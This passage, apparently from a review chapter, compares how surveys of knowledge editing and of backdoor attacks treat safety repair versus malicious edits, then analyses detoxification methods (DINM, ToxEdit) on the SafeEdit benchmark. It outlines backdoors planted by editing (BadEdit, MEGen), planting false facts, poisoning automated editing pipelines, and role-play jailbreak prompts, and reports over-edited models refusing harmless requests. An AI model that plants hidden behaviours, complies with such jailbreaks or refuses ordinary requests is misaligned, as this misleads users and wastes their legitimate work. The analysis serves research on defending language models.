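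In this chapter, Wang and colleagues present misinformation as a problem that editing solves. They point out that the understanding of COVID-19 changed as researchers gathered data, and that a fact-checking model with outdated information could itself spread falsehoods. After the marathon edit, the model labels the claim that Kipchoge holds the record as false instead of true. The same kind of edit could make the model label a true claim as false, but the chapter contains no example of that.

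False edits do appear elsewhere in the survey, as tests of a method. BIRD is meant to make an edit hold in both directions. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model edited to give London as the capital of France. If asked which country London is the capital of, the model should then answer "France". The edit is useful only as a test of how consistently a new fact carries over into other answers, which matters to an attacker as much as to a developer.

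Besides efficacy, generality and locality, Wang and colleagues list retainability, scalability and portability as metrics. Retainability is how well the model performs after successive edits, and scalability is how much accuracy drops when someone applies many edits at once. Portability is whether the edited model also correctly answers questions whose answers follow logically from the edit. If an edit changes who is president, for example, the model should also name the new president's party. An attacker would value portability too, because a falsehood is more convincing when the model's other answers agree with it.

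Safety repair gets much less room than factual updating. The methods chapter has one sentence on DINM, the detoxification method, and one on DEPN, which looks for neurons that store private information. Wang and colleagues explain that DINM finds the layers to change by comparing the model's internal representations of toxic and non-toxic text. They do not report its strong results, so readers of this survey would probably underestimate what editing can do for safety.

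Wang and colleagues discuss bias repair under future directions, in a paragraph of about 155 words on "Editable Fairness" that twice calls editing "promising". Their example is a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, where editing could give the model a more nuanced picture of a profession. They cite five works, but only the one on a method called REMEDI is a study of editing.

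Their chapter on datasets describes how the REMEDI researchers used such biographies. They took one sentence from a biography, shortened the person's name to the first name, and asked the model for the person's occupation. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the true occupation first among 28. This test measures accuracy for one person at a time, although fairness, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, usually concerns groups. An edited model could score well overall and still be more accurate for men than for women, so a high score would not show whether the edit had made the model fairer.

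This survey is mainly about editing for maintenance, and both safety uses are minor topics in it.

### Warnings without studies of attacks

Wang and colleagues discuss misuse in a paragraph headed "Robust Editing". About 60 of its 140 words deal with robustness in general, meaning a model's ability to stay accurate and resist hostile inputs. One sentence describes how someone could edit harmful knowledge into a model and turn it into a tool for misinformation. That sentence cites Stanford Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA, which is not a study of an attack by editing. The paragraph's other two citations are to papers on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output.

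The defence that Wang and colleagues suggest is also doubtful. They want editing techniques to recognise and counteract unwanted inputs. That could help a company that runs an editing service refuse suspicious edits, but it would not stop an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and the code for an editor, since the attacker could run the code without the filter. Wang and colleagues say that safeguards matter more as developers release the weights of their models, but they don't propose one for that case.

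Two other future directions that Wang and colleagues suggest carry a risk they do not discuss. The first is automatic discovery of editing targets, in which software collects new knowledge from sources such as websites and social media. In the simplest version, the software queries the model about each new fact and edits every wrong answer. The only drawback Wang and colleagues name is that this is inefficient, but people who can post on those sites could try to plant falsehoods in the model without touching its weights. The second is continual editing, where a developer corrects a model as soon as users report wrong answers. Users could abuse this by agreeing to report a correct answer as wrong.

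Mazzia and colleagues are more direct about the danger. They open their survey with the usual case for repair, but end it by warning that malicious actors could use editing to insert backdoors, vulnerabilities, hidden behaviours or harmful tendencies. They add that such dual use is common in machine learning. Mitchell and colleagues say nearly the same thing in their ethics statement for MEND, but the survey cites neither that statement nor any study of an attack.

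The most useful point in the survey by Mazzia and colleagues is that some editing methods change weights in ways that are not easy to interpret. An inspector can see that a matrix has changed but still has to work out what the change does. They also say that methods which add components to a model can be easier to interpret, because each addition often has an identifiable function. Developers who want outsiders to check their edits could therefore prefer these methods. This would do little to restrain attackers, who can choose whichever method is hardest to inspect.

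Mazzia and colleagues also call for "edit verification", meaning techniques that detect and prevent malicious edits, and for standard ways to audit and certify edited models. These are sensible goals, but preventing an edit, unlike detecting one afterwards, requires control over who can change the weights or publish the file. Detection is also difficult. If the original model is available, an auditor can compare the two to see which weights have changed, but would still have to establish what the change was for, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights too. Mazzia and colleagues leave these problems to future research.

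They discuss safety repair even more briefly. In one bullet of about 50 words, they suggest that editing could correct biases, remove harmful tendencies or add "desired values and principles". They call this "ethical editing" and expect it to bring AI systems into line with human values. They do not say whose values an editor should choose when people disagree. That question links the two uses, because an edit meant to add a desired value may seem to someone else to plant a hidden bias.

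Mazzia and colleagues treat removing data for privacy, security or legal reasons mainly as a task for machine unlearning, which they regard as a neighbouring field. This partly explains why their survey has so little on repair. Zhang and colleagues instead include several unlearning methods among the applications of editing.

### Repair at length and attack in one sentence

Zhang and colleagues divide the applications of editing into four groups: efficient machine learning, AI-generated content, trustworthy AI and personalised agents. Their passage on trustworthy AI has parts on toxicity, bias and privacy. Each part is at least 300 words long and describes three studies of repair.

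For toxicity, the surveys describe methods that act on different parts of a model. Geva and colleagues found neurons in the feed-forward layers that promote harmful words, then removed those words. Li and colleagues cut a few of the causal routes inside the model that lead to an unwanted behaviour. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to build an "expert" and an "anti-expert", then isolated and removed only the anti-expert's faulty ability, so that general skills such as arithmetic would survive.

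Zhang and colleagues say that most such methods work at the level of single words, so the edited model can lose the ability to discuss a sensitive subject at all. For example, a model that cannot produce the word "bomb" can't warn anyone against building one. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for methods that work on meaning and hold up against a wide range of hostile prompts.

The part on bias covers REMEDI, a method by Yu and colleagues that changes only the weights with the most influence on a particular kind of bias, and DAMA. DAMA builds on ROME and MEMIT. It looks for directions in the model's internal states that carry a stereotype and edits feed-forward layers with an orthogonal projection, an operation that can remove the part of a vector lying along a chosen direction. If u is a direction of length one, the projection turns a vector x into

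x' = x − (uᵀx)u.

For example, if u = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The projection removes whatever the first coordinate encoded and leaves the second unchanged. This works well only if the stereotype has a direction to itself, because the projection also removes any useful information in that direction. Zhang and colleagues report that DAMA reduced gender bias without hurting performance on unrelated tasks. They add that editing may not address systemic biases in the training data, which also call for better data and model design.

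To protect privacy, Jang and colleagues trained models to stop producing particular knowledge, while Ishibashi and Shimodaira developed a technique they call knowledge sanitisation. DEPN finds neurons linked to private information and sets their activations to zero. Zhang and colleagues also test privacy repair in their benchmark, KnowEdit. One of its datasets contains questions such as "What is John Smith's address?", to which the edited model should reply "I don't know". A separate set of questions tests whether the model has kept the knowledge it should keep.

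Safety repair is a small part of the experiments. Of the 5,653 test cases in KnowEdit's six datasets, only 80 concern private information and none concern toxic language. Another 885 use counterfactual facts, as CounterFact does.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives safety repair a good deal of space, but its chapter on applications gives no figure for how much any safety method reduced toxicity, bias or leaks. They write that a method "significantly reduces" bias or the exposure of private data, so a reader cannot tell whether the reduction was large enough to matter. They do give figures for factual updating, such as MedEdit's increase in accuracy on medical questions from 44.46 to 48.54 per cent.

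The only sentence on attack, in the middle of the part on toxicity, mentions a study in which researchers used editing to plant backdoors in language models "with diverse attack targets". The next sentences return to safe responses. Zhang and colleagues do not explain in this passage what a backdoor is, how the trigger works, how often the attack succeeded or how to defend against it. In the introduction, they say their discussion of broader impacts focuses on aspects such as energy consumption and interpretability.

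If coverage should be proportional to the studies cited, 18 words on the attack are too few. With nine studies of repair and one of attack, the attack would get a tenth of the passage, or about 110 words. By the same standard, Wang and colleagues give misuse too much space, since they devote about 40 per cent of their safety discussion to it but cite three studies of repair and none of attack. These calculations depend on which studies the authors chose to cite. Authors who do not look for studies of attacks will find few to report, so a survey's coverage can be proportional to its citations and still misrepresent the field.

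### Permanent edits and other double-edged benefits

Zhang and colleagues present permanence as an advantage of changing a model's weights. They describe the changes made by a method that erases concepts from image generators as "irreversible even if a user has access to the model's weights". Permanence would appeal to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability before releasing a model, but the claim is too strong as a general rule, since a user who can change the weights can retrain the model.

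Zhang and colleagues compare language models with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between items. Someone can change a link in a knowledge graph and then change it back to recover the original exactly, but the researchers say that a similar attempt in a language model fails because each edit affects knowledge stored across many parameters. A second edit could still bring back an erased answer, even if it left other small changes in the weights.

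Edits that are hard to reverse are a bigger problem for users than for developers. A developer who regrets an edit can return to a saved copy of the model, but a user who downloads a maliciously edited model may not have a clean copy or know that one is needed. Zhang and colleagues mention that T-Patcher and IKE allow easy reversal because they keep an edit separate from the original weights. That helps a developer who chooses one of these methods for a repair, but an attacker has an incentive to choose a method that is harder to reverse.

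Watermarking shows how hard it is to sort edits into good and bad. A model's owner can use editing to put a watermark into the model and later prove where it came from. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a benefit that this need not affect the model's performance, but an attacker wants the same from a backdoor. The two uses differ in their purpose and in whether the people affected have agreed to them.

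The other use is the personalised agent. Zhang and colleagues compare model editing with gene editing and suggest that it could permanently give an agent particular knowledge, values and rules. They cite work on editing a model's personality and suggest that an agent could share a user's preferences and opinions. Such an agent may be more pleasant to use, but if someone other than the user chooses the opinions, the same edit could covertly influence the user. The passage describes the technique as a service to the user and does not mention this possibility.

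### What the authors could have cited

The main studies of attacks by editing appeared in 2024. The surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Mazzia and colleagues first came out in 2023, when there was little to cite except the PoisonGPT demonstration and short warnings in methods papers. That is a good reason for the first versions to contain no experiments on attacks. Both groups have since revised their surveys, but neither reference list includes PoisonGPT.

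The revised survey by Wang and colleagues cites papers up to May 2024, and 25 entries in its reference list are from that year. Most of the 25 are about new methods, benchmarks or side effects. One is the DINM paper on detoxification, and none is a study of an attack. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* came out at the end of July 2024, too late to be included. But dates alone don't easily explain why a list with so much recent work has no attack studies. The authors may have searched mainly for methods and ways to test them, which would leave out security research.

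Mazzia and colleagues cite papers up to July 2024, including the report on Meta's Llama 3 models. But only six of their references are from that year, which suggests they lightly revised the survey. We can therefore infer less about their priorities from the fact that they cite no attack. They had already identified backdoors as a danger and asked for ways to detect them.

Zhang and colleagues published their survey in January 2024. Its fifth version includes AlphaEdit, a method from October 2024, when several studies of attacks were already available. The passage on trustworthy AI still cites only one of these studies and credits it to "Anonymous". Papers carry that label while under blind review, so Zhang and colleagues probably cited it then and never updated the entry. They knew of evidence that editing could plant a backdoor but did not expand on it when they revised the survey.

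### Whether the surveys overlooked the risk

These surveys show that some researchers had noticed the risks of editing, although Youssef and colleagues argue in their position paper that the risks have been largely overlooked. Mazzia and colleagues wrote that the risks "must not be overlooked" in a text whose latest reference dates from a year before the position paper appeared at ICML. They also asked for the kind of checks on edited models that Youssef and colleagues later wanted from sharing platforms.

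The claim is more convincing if it means that few survey authors examined the risks. The passages on misuse do not explain what access an attacker needs, how an edited model reaches its victims, or how much time and money an attack takes. This is a serious gap because the surveys explain in detail how to edit a model but not how to judge an edit that somebody else has made.

But Wang et al. and Mazzia et al. also give safety repair little attention, describing it as promising without reporting any results. Both surveys therefore neglect safety in general, and it would be misleading to say that they favour repair over misuse. Only the passage by Zhang et al. does.

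One reason surveys say little about misuse may be how reviewers see the purpose of a survey. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier reviews for being too brief, concentrating on implementation, or saying too little about categories, datasets and applications, but they criticise none for leaving out misuse. If reviewers judge each other by how many methods they cover, they would get little credit for a chapter on attackers.

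The surveys give more attention to unintended harm than to attacks. Wang and colleagues describe two datasets that test for it. One uses 7,500 cases to test whether contradictory edits make a model's answers less consistent, and the other uses 5,000 to test whether changing a fact damages related knowledge. Zhang and colleagues discuss both problems when they explain why editing a language model is harder than editing a database. These problems concern everyone who edits a model, so they belong in a survey of methods, but studying them does not replace research on attackers, who can discard a damaged copy.

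### What word counts miss

The word counts depend on which passages one counts as discussing repair or misuse. The "Robust Editing" paragraph has about 140 words, but a strict reader might count only the 25-word sentence about malicious editing as a discussion of misuse. The ratio of words on repair to words on misuse in that survey would then rise from about three to two to more than eight to one. The choice matters less for the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which has over 900 words on repair and 18 on attack even without its general introduction to trustworthy AI.

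A passage's length also doesn't show how useful it is. The 18 words by Zhang and colleagues direct the reader to an experiment, which neither of the 140-word passages does. But Mazzia and colleagues suggest ways to respond to malicious editing, which a reader who runs a model-sharing platform might find more useful than another citation.

The three surveys together contain about 1,330 words on repair and 300 on misuse, but this ratio of more than four to one is misleading because a single passage supplies four fifths of the words on repair. The chapter by Mazzia and colleagues has more words on misuse than on repair. The sample is also small and old by the standards of the field. Surveys written in 2025 or 2026 can draw on far more studies of attacks, and these three can't show how newer surveys use that work.

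## How surveys of backdoors and of AI safety classify editing

Surveys of backdoor attacks on language models present model editing as a way to plant a backdoor and leave out its use in making models safer. A large survey of language-model safety introduces editing as routine maintenance. Surveys of editing discuss far more studies of repair than of attack. The attack and safety uses of editing are therefore covered largely in separate literatures, although some researchers appear to contribute to both.

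### Editing as a stage in a model's life

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers language models from data collection to commercial use. It draws on more than 800 papers according to its introduction, and more than 900 according to its abstract. The abstract lists model editing among promising research directions, in a phrase that begins "safety in data generation". This could mean using editing for safety or making editing itself safe.

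In their introduction, Kun Wang and colleagues group editing with unlearning as ways to update a model's knowledge efficiently and keep the model usable after release. They give the two techniques a separate chapter, which covers efficient updates and conflicts between pieces of knowledge. The chapter before it, on fine-tuning, and the chapter after it, on deployed models, both cover attack, defence and evaluation. The fine-tuning chapter also covers how to restore a model's safety after a breach, a task for which developers could use editing. The outline shows only what each chapter emphasises, but readers using it to find material on attacks or safety repair would turn to chapters other than the one on editing.

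Backdoors come up much earlier in the survey, in the chapter on data. Kun Wang and colleagues cite studies in which poisoning as little as 0.1 per cent of the training data had effects that survived extensive fine-tuning. Data safety is a sensible heading for attacks that work through a dataset, but not for malicious edits, which change the weights of a finished model and need little or no training data.

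Kun Wang and colleagues also compare 25 earlier surveys of language models and agents, and mark about three quarters as leaving editing out. They tick the rest as including it, but don't indicate whether those surveys treat editing as a repair or as a threat.

### Editing among the backdoor attacks

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort attacks by whether they occur during pre-training, fine-tuning or inference. They place model editing under pre-training, in a section called "Backdoor via Model Editing", and distinguish it from data poisoning.

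Their broad definition of editing covers backdoors that an attacker adds by changing a model's parameters, neurons or architecture, including by fine-tuning on poisoned data. Of the ten attacks in the section, only BadEdit and MEGen are clearly edits in the narrower sense of a targeted change without retraining. A third is borderline because it changes only the vector that represents the trigger word. Most of the others involve training on poisoned data, but one hides the backdoor in the model's architecture and another steers the model's internal states while it runs. Counting all ten would overstate the number of studies on editing in the narrower sense by a factor of up to five.

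Classifying these attacks under pre-training is also misleading. Zhou and colleagues write that attackers in this phase typically have some access to the training process and its data. Yet they describe BadEdit as needing no retraining, and its targets, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, are finished models that anyone can download. In their overview of 31 attacks, they label MEGen "white-box" (the attacker has full access to the model's internals) and BadEdit "gray-box" (partial access). This difference is hard to explain, because both attacks overwrite weights.

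Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, divide attacks into those that fine-tune all of a model's parameters, those that fine-tune a small number, and those that involve no fine-tuning. The survey's four sentences on BadEdit appear under the first group, although they describe an attack that directly changes a small number of parameters and needs few computing resources.

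BadEdit does not fit the category without fine-tuning either, because Zhao and colleagues define that category as attacks that rely only on the model's own reasoning, for example through malicious instructions in a prompt. Their scheme has no category for attacks that change the weights without fine-tuning, as editing does. They conclude that attacks which fine-tune all parameters demand extensive computing resources, and they recommend research on attacks that avoid fine-tuning. Someone who relied on their classification would wrongly conclude that BadEdit demands extensive computing resources.

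The steering attack is also hard to classify. Zhou and colleagues count it as model editing, while Zhao and colleagues list it among attacks without fine-tuning.

### Repair under other names

Both backdoor surveys cover defences that change a model's weights, which Zhou and colleagues call "model reconstruction and repairment" and Zhao and colleagues call "model modification". These defences aim to remove the hidden behaviour and preserve the model's performance, which is close to what a developer wants from an edit. Neither survey discusses detoxification by editing, or the use of an editor such as ROME to remove a backdoor.

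One of these defences, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are not primarily active on clean inputs and then trains the model further on clean data. DEPN, which Zhang and colleagues include among the applications of editing, switches off neurons linked to private information. Both methods disable selected neurons to remove unwanted behaviour, but editing researchers classify DEPN as editing, while backdoor researchers classify fine-pruning as pruning. Backdoor surveys therefore lack editing repairs partly because the two fields use different names for similar methods.

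The two fields can also judge the same property differently. Some editing methods add parameters to a model, which Zhou and colleagues consider a limitation for an attacker because a defender can easily detect them, while Mazzia and colleagues consider it an advantage because the added parameters can make an edit easier to interpret.

Zhao and colleagues discuss protective uses of backdoors, which they call "a double-edged sword". A model's owner can use a backdoor as a watermark to detect copying, and developers can link a secret prompt to safe answers so that the model better resists harmful fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues list watermarking as a benefit of editing, so both literatures include this application.

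In the same passage, Zhao and colleagues cite one study that used unlearning to remove a backdoor and another in which a malicious unlearning request activated one. They cover both uses of unlearning in a few sentences but do not do the same for editing.

### How many studies each survey discusses

Comparing two editing surveys with two backdoor surveys shows how far the literatures diverge. The editing surveys are the two in the previous section that discuss studies of safety repair. The backdoor surveys both concentrate on language models and cite work from after BadEdit appeared in March 2024, so there was at least one attack by editing for them to discuss. *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is less suitable because it deals mainly with other neural networks and turns to language models at the end.

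| Survey | Subject | Studies of attacks by editing | Studies of safety repair by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Editing | 0 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Editing | 1 | 9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Backdoors | 2 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Backdoors | 1 | 0 |

The editing surveys together have twelve entries for repair and one for attack. The backdoor surveys have none for repair and three for attack, two of which are for BadEdit. The counts for the editing surveys come from the previous section, and the count for Zhang and colleagues covers only their passage on trustworthy AI.

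Zhao and colleagues cite one other paper on editing, a benchmark called AKEW, which is neither an attack nor a safety repair. Two of the survey's authors, Xiaobao Wu and Luu Anh Tuan, also wrote that benchmark. The survey cites papers from as late as December 2024 but omits MEGen, which came out that August.

The counts depend on what qualifies as editing. Counting the pruning of neurons or other parts of a model would raise the number of repairs from zero to at least three for Zhou and colleagues and two for Zhao and colleagues. Counting every attack under the heading "Backdoor via Model Editing" would raise the number of attacks for Zhou and colleagues from two to ten. Four surveys are also a small sample. Still, neither backdoor survey includes an example of the kind of safety repair that editing researchers discuss most, such as reducing toxicity or bias.

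### Similar tests with different meanings

The separation makes results harder to compare, because the two fields test similar properties in different ways. Zhao and colleagues express the training goal of a backdoor attack as follows:

minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y′).

Here f is the model under attack and L measures its error. The input x is clean and has the label y, while x′ contains the trigger and y′ is the attacker's chosen output. The term for x preserves normal behaviour, and the term for x′ trains the hidden behaviour. Model editing has a similar two-part goal, but it requires the other outputs to stay unchanged, whereas this formula favours outputs that match the labels.

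The metrics differ accordingly:

| Property in editing | Nearest counterpart in backdoor research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Attack success rate | The rate covers inputs that contain the trigger |
| Generality | No close counterpart | "Generalizability" means that an attack method adapts to other datasets, tasks and models |
| Locality | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy measures whether answers are right, not whether they have changed |

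For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 ordinary questions correctly before an attack. After the attack, it gets the ten it had missed right but ten others wrong. Its clean accuracy is still 90 per cent, although 20 answers have changed. If locality is the share of unchanged answers, it is 80 per cent. An attack can therefore look harmless in a backdoor study but do damage that an editing researcher would notice.

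"Stealth" causes a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues call an attack stealthy when its trigger looks natural in the input, as a style of writing can. The position paper by Youssef and colleagues calls an edit stealthy when it has few side effects. That is closer to what Zhao and colleagues call "non-destructiveness", which means that the model keeps its performance on clean inputs. A claim that an attack is stealthy may therefore be about either the prompt or the rest of the model's behaviour.

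### What a reader of one literature would miss

A security team that read only the two backdoor surveys would learn that attackers can edit a model, but not that developers use the same technique to reduce toxicity, bias and leaks of private data. If the team then advised a company to ban editing tools, it could not take into account that the ban would also prevent those repairs.

The team might also underestimate accidental damage. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the side effects of editing, including distorted knowledge and weaker general abilities. A test of clean accuracy on one task, such as classifying film reviews, could miss both.

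Developers who read only surveys of editing would miss most of the analysis of attackers and defences. Zhou and colleagues describe what access each attack requires, and they criticise some editing attacks for focusing on simple goals, such as making a binary classifier choose the wrong label. They argue that attacks on open-ended answers need more study because people use language models to get such answers. Their criticism suggests that researchers may learn little from simple classification tasks about the danger to a chatbot's users.

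Zhao and colleagues also warn that many defences assume the model is already compromised. Applying them to every model would waste resources and could make sound models worse. They ask for an efficient way to check first whether a model contains a backdoor.

Zhou and colleagues prefer that a model's provider protect it, because users cannot realistically know that it contains a backdoor. This is reasonable when the provider is honest and the danger comes from poisoned data, but it does not help when someone edits an open-weight model to add a backdoor and uploads it, because the provider is then the attacker.

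Both kinds of survey leave a gap in covering malicious edits that plant a false fact, which appears whenever anyone asks about the subject, with no special trigger. Backdoor surveys concentrate on attacks with triggers, and many of the defences they cover look for suspicious inputs, which an ordinary question is not. The editing surveys discuss no study of this kind of attack either. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* examines it, but is also missing from the bibliography of Zhao and colleagues, although it came out months before their latest references.

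### Possible reasons for the split

Surveys may separate repair from attack partly because researchers look for gaps within their own field, and the surveys give some support for this explanation. Zhao and colleagues justify their review by arguing that earlier reviews of backdoors focus on trigger design or on special cases such as federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. Wang and colleagues likewise contrast their survey with earlier reviews of language models and of editing. Neither group presents the separation between repair and attack as the gap it wants to fill.

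Scope also explains part of the split. A survey of backdoors need not cover toxic language. But editing to remove a backdoor would fall within its scope, and neither backdoor survey discusses an example under the name "editing".

The other explanations are conjecture. Search terms may play a part. The titles of the BadEdit and MEGen papers contain "model editing" and either "backdoor" or "backdooring", so a search for either topic could find them. A search for backdoors would probably miss the paper on DINM, the detoxification method, because its title uses "detoxifying" and "knowledge editing" instead. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* also lacks the word "backdoor" in its title.

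Audience may also matter, since security specialists want to know about threats and developers want methods that work. The place of publication seems a weaker explanation, because Zhou and colleagues published their survey in *Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, which is not a specialist security journal.

The two groups of researchers also probably know each other's work. Luu Anh Tuan, a co-author of the backdoor survey by Zhao and colleagues, is also an author of the full-stack safety survey. So is Ningyu Zhang, one of the researchers who initiated the editing survey by Zhang and colleagues. Three names from the BadEdit paper, Tianlin Li, Tianwei Zhang and Yang Liu, appear on the full-stack survey too. Some of these names are common, but if they belong to the same people, the full-stack survey had authors with experience of both editing and attacks that use it. Its introduction still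 presents editing as a way to keep models up to date, which suggests that this division of the subject can persist even among researchers who know both sides.

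## How well editing removes toxic and unsafe behaviour

A single edit can make a language model refuse most of the harmful requests in a standard test. In later experiments, some edited models also refused harmless requests, and others scored well only because they produced repetitive nonsense. The evidence supports detoxification by editing for certain models and small numbers of edits, but not as a general remedy.

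Much of this research builds on DINM, a 2024 detoxification method by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*). ROME and MEMIT were unsuitable for detoxification because they need a named subject to find the right weights, and a harmful request may not have one.

### The SafeEdit benchmark

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit to test whether an edit makes a model safer. They used GPT-4 to write 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories such as illegal activities, bias and privacy. One question is where to sell stolen art. They also collected 48 attack prompts, which wrap a question in other text to get past a model's safeguards. Some set up a role-play, and one includes an offer of a ten-dollar tip. For each pairing of a question with an attack prompt, they used GPT-4 to generate a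 safe answer and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to generate a mostly unsafe one.

The benchmark has 4,050 training cases, 2,700 validation cases and 1,350 test cases. Each part has its own questions and its own 15 attack prompts, so a method cannot do well on the test by memorising the training cases. But the 1,350 test cases combine only 90 questions with 15 attacks, so the test is less varied than its size suggests.

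The main metric is defence success, the share of cases in which the edited model responds safely to the prompt used for the edit. Defence generalisation covers four other kinds of prompt: the same question without an attack, the same question with a new attack, a new question with the same attack, and a new question with a new attack. The two metrics correspond to efficacy and generality in factual editing.

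A classifier labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues trained it on answers that human experts had labelled, and its labels matched the experts' in about 97 per cent of test cases. It checks only for safety, so an answer can pass without being helpful or even coherent.

### How DINM picks a layer and changes it

Starting from its one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, DINM works in four steps:

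1. It runs the safe and unsafe answers through the model and records the internal state after each layer.
2. It picks the layer where the two states are furthest apart, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic layer. In symbols, this is the layer ℓ with the largest ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖, where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ and the bars denote distance.
3. It freezes all the model's weights except the second matrix in that layer's feed-forward part, the same kind of matrix that ROME changes.
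4. It adjusts this matrix in ten steps of gradient descent.

The adjustment minimises a total loss with two parts:

L = 0.1 × L_edit + L_keep

L_edit is −log P(safe answer | harmful prompt), which falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. L_keep measures how far the edited model's output on a harmless question has moved from the original model's. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

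DINM also adds a short instruction to the end of every user request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The instruction stays after the edit, so DINM changes both the weights and the prompt.

The choice of layer affects how safe the edited model's answers are. When Wang and colleagues edited layer 32 of Mistral-7B, the last layer, an average of 96.6 per cent of answers were safe, compared with between 67.9 and 77.6 per cent when they edited layer 1, 15 or 31. However, the search chose layer 32 for all 1,350 test cases, so a fixed rule to edit the last layer would have given the same result for this model.

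It is less clear whether toxicity resides in the chosen layer. Wang and colleagues estimated that DINM reduced the toxicity of the edited matrix by 2.72 per cent. Two conventional training methods barely changed the matrix's toxicity but altered the signals entering it. The researchers suggest that DINM partly erases toxic content while the other methods bypass it, though they call this explanation hypothetical. But DINM changes nothing before the edited matrix, so the signals entering it could not have changed for a given text.

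### What a single edit achieved

The table gives the percentage of safe answers before and after an edit with DINM. The researchers started from the original model for each test case, so every result describes a model with one edit.

| Prompt | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, before | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for the edit | 44.4 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 95.4 |
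| Question without an attack | 84.3 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 99.2 |
| Same question, new attack | 22.0 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 95.0 |
| New question, same attack | 46.6 | 96.6 | 43.3 | 99.6 |
| New question, new attack | 21.2 | 77.5 | 48.7 | 93.6 |

The improvement carries over to questions not used in the edit. For LLaMA2, it carries over less well to new attacks, which suggests that the edited model responds partly to the wording of the attack it was edited on. This weakens the repair because attackers can change their wording.

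The added instruction alone produces about half of the gain. Averaged over the five kinds of prompt, LLaMA2 gave 43.7 per cent safe answers before the edit, 64.8 per cent with only the instruction, and 88.6 per cent with both the instruction and the edit. Mistral rose from 46.1 per cent to 71.6 per cent with only the instruction and 96.6 per cent with both. The edit alone worked better than the instruction alone, at 81.7 per cent for LLaMA2 and 80.3 per cent for Mistral. The headline results therefore overstate what the edit does by itself, though it still contributes a good deal.

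Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a separate test on Mistral, 93.7 per cent of answers were safe after DPO, which used the whole training set, and 97.1 per cent after DINM, which used one example. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2 to 6.1 per cent with DPO and to 42.9 per cent with DINM. DPO's steep fall may be due as much to how the researchers trained the model as to the method itself.

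The result also depends on which example the developer chooses. With three different examples, LLaMA2 gave 84.3, 87.5 and 92.8 per cent safe answers on the separate test. With the same three examples, Mistral's accuracy on general knowledge ranged from 36.6 to 47.5 per cent. A developer would have to try several edits and test each one, so needing only one example is less convenient than it sounds.

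### Over-editing and the ToxEdit method

Some edited models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, a fault known as over-editing. Wang and colleagues saw it in Mistral. When they asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited model's output was usually an apology and a statement that it had no opinions.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, found that the problem could be severe. They gave models harmless instructions before and after editing and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. They call this score defence locality, and a score near 100 means that the edit hardly changed the answers. They also measured the fluency of answers to harmless requests, which is low for repetitive text.

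| Model | Method | Defence generalisation (%) | Defence locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | No edit | 33.0 | – | 7.89 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 1.20 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 | 8.07 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | No edit | 43.5 | – | 7.66 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | DINM | 86.7 | 13.6 | 3.43 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | ToxEdit | 98.7 | 98.0 | 7.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No edit | 20.6 | – | 7.41 |
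| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DINM | 74.0 | 66.2 | 6.69 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ToxEdit | 98.0 | 94.6 | 7.22 |

DINM made LLaMA3 almost completely safe by the usual measure, but the edited model's answers to harmless instructions had little in common with those it gave before editing. A general-knowledge test would not have revealed this, since accuracy fell only from 64.8 to 63.0 per cent. The small loss of general ability that Wang and colleagues reported for LLaMA2 therefore does not show that the edited model remained useful to ordinary users.

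Lu and colleagues' ToxEdit method is designed to apply its edit only when a request is harmful. It copies one feed-forward matrix and trains the copy to produce safe answers, leaving the original in place. A small classifier uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to detect whether the prompt is harmful. If it is classified as harmful, the model uses the edited copy. Otherwise, the model uses the original.

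Lu and colleagues trained ToxEdit's classifiers on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and placed the final classifier at the layer where it best distinguished the two types. ToxEdit therefore needs much more data than DINM, which uses a single example. It is also closer to methods that store edits outside the original weights, such as SERAC, than to ROME.

ToxEdit protects harmless requests mainly through its classifier. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and always used the edited matrix, LLaMA3's defence locality dropped from 95.4 to 6.7 per cent, while defence generalisation rose slightly, from 98.6 to 99.3 per cent. So the edit alone is about as indiscriminate as DINM's. A developer with such an accurate classifier could instead have it trigger a fixed refusal, without editing the model. The main comparison uses only editing methods as baselines, so it does not show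 whether ToxEdit is better than this simpler option.

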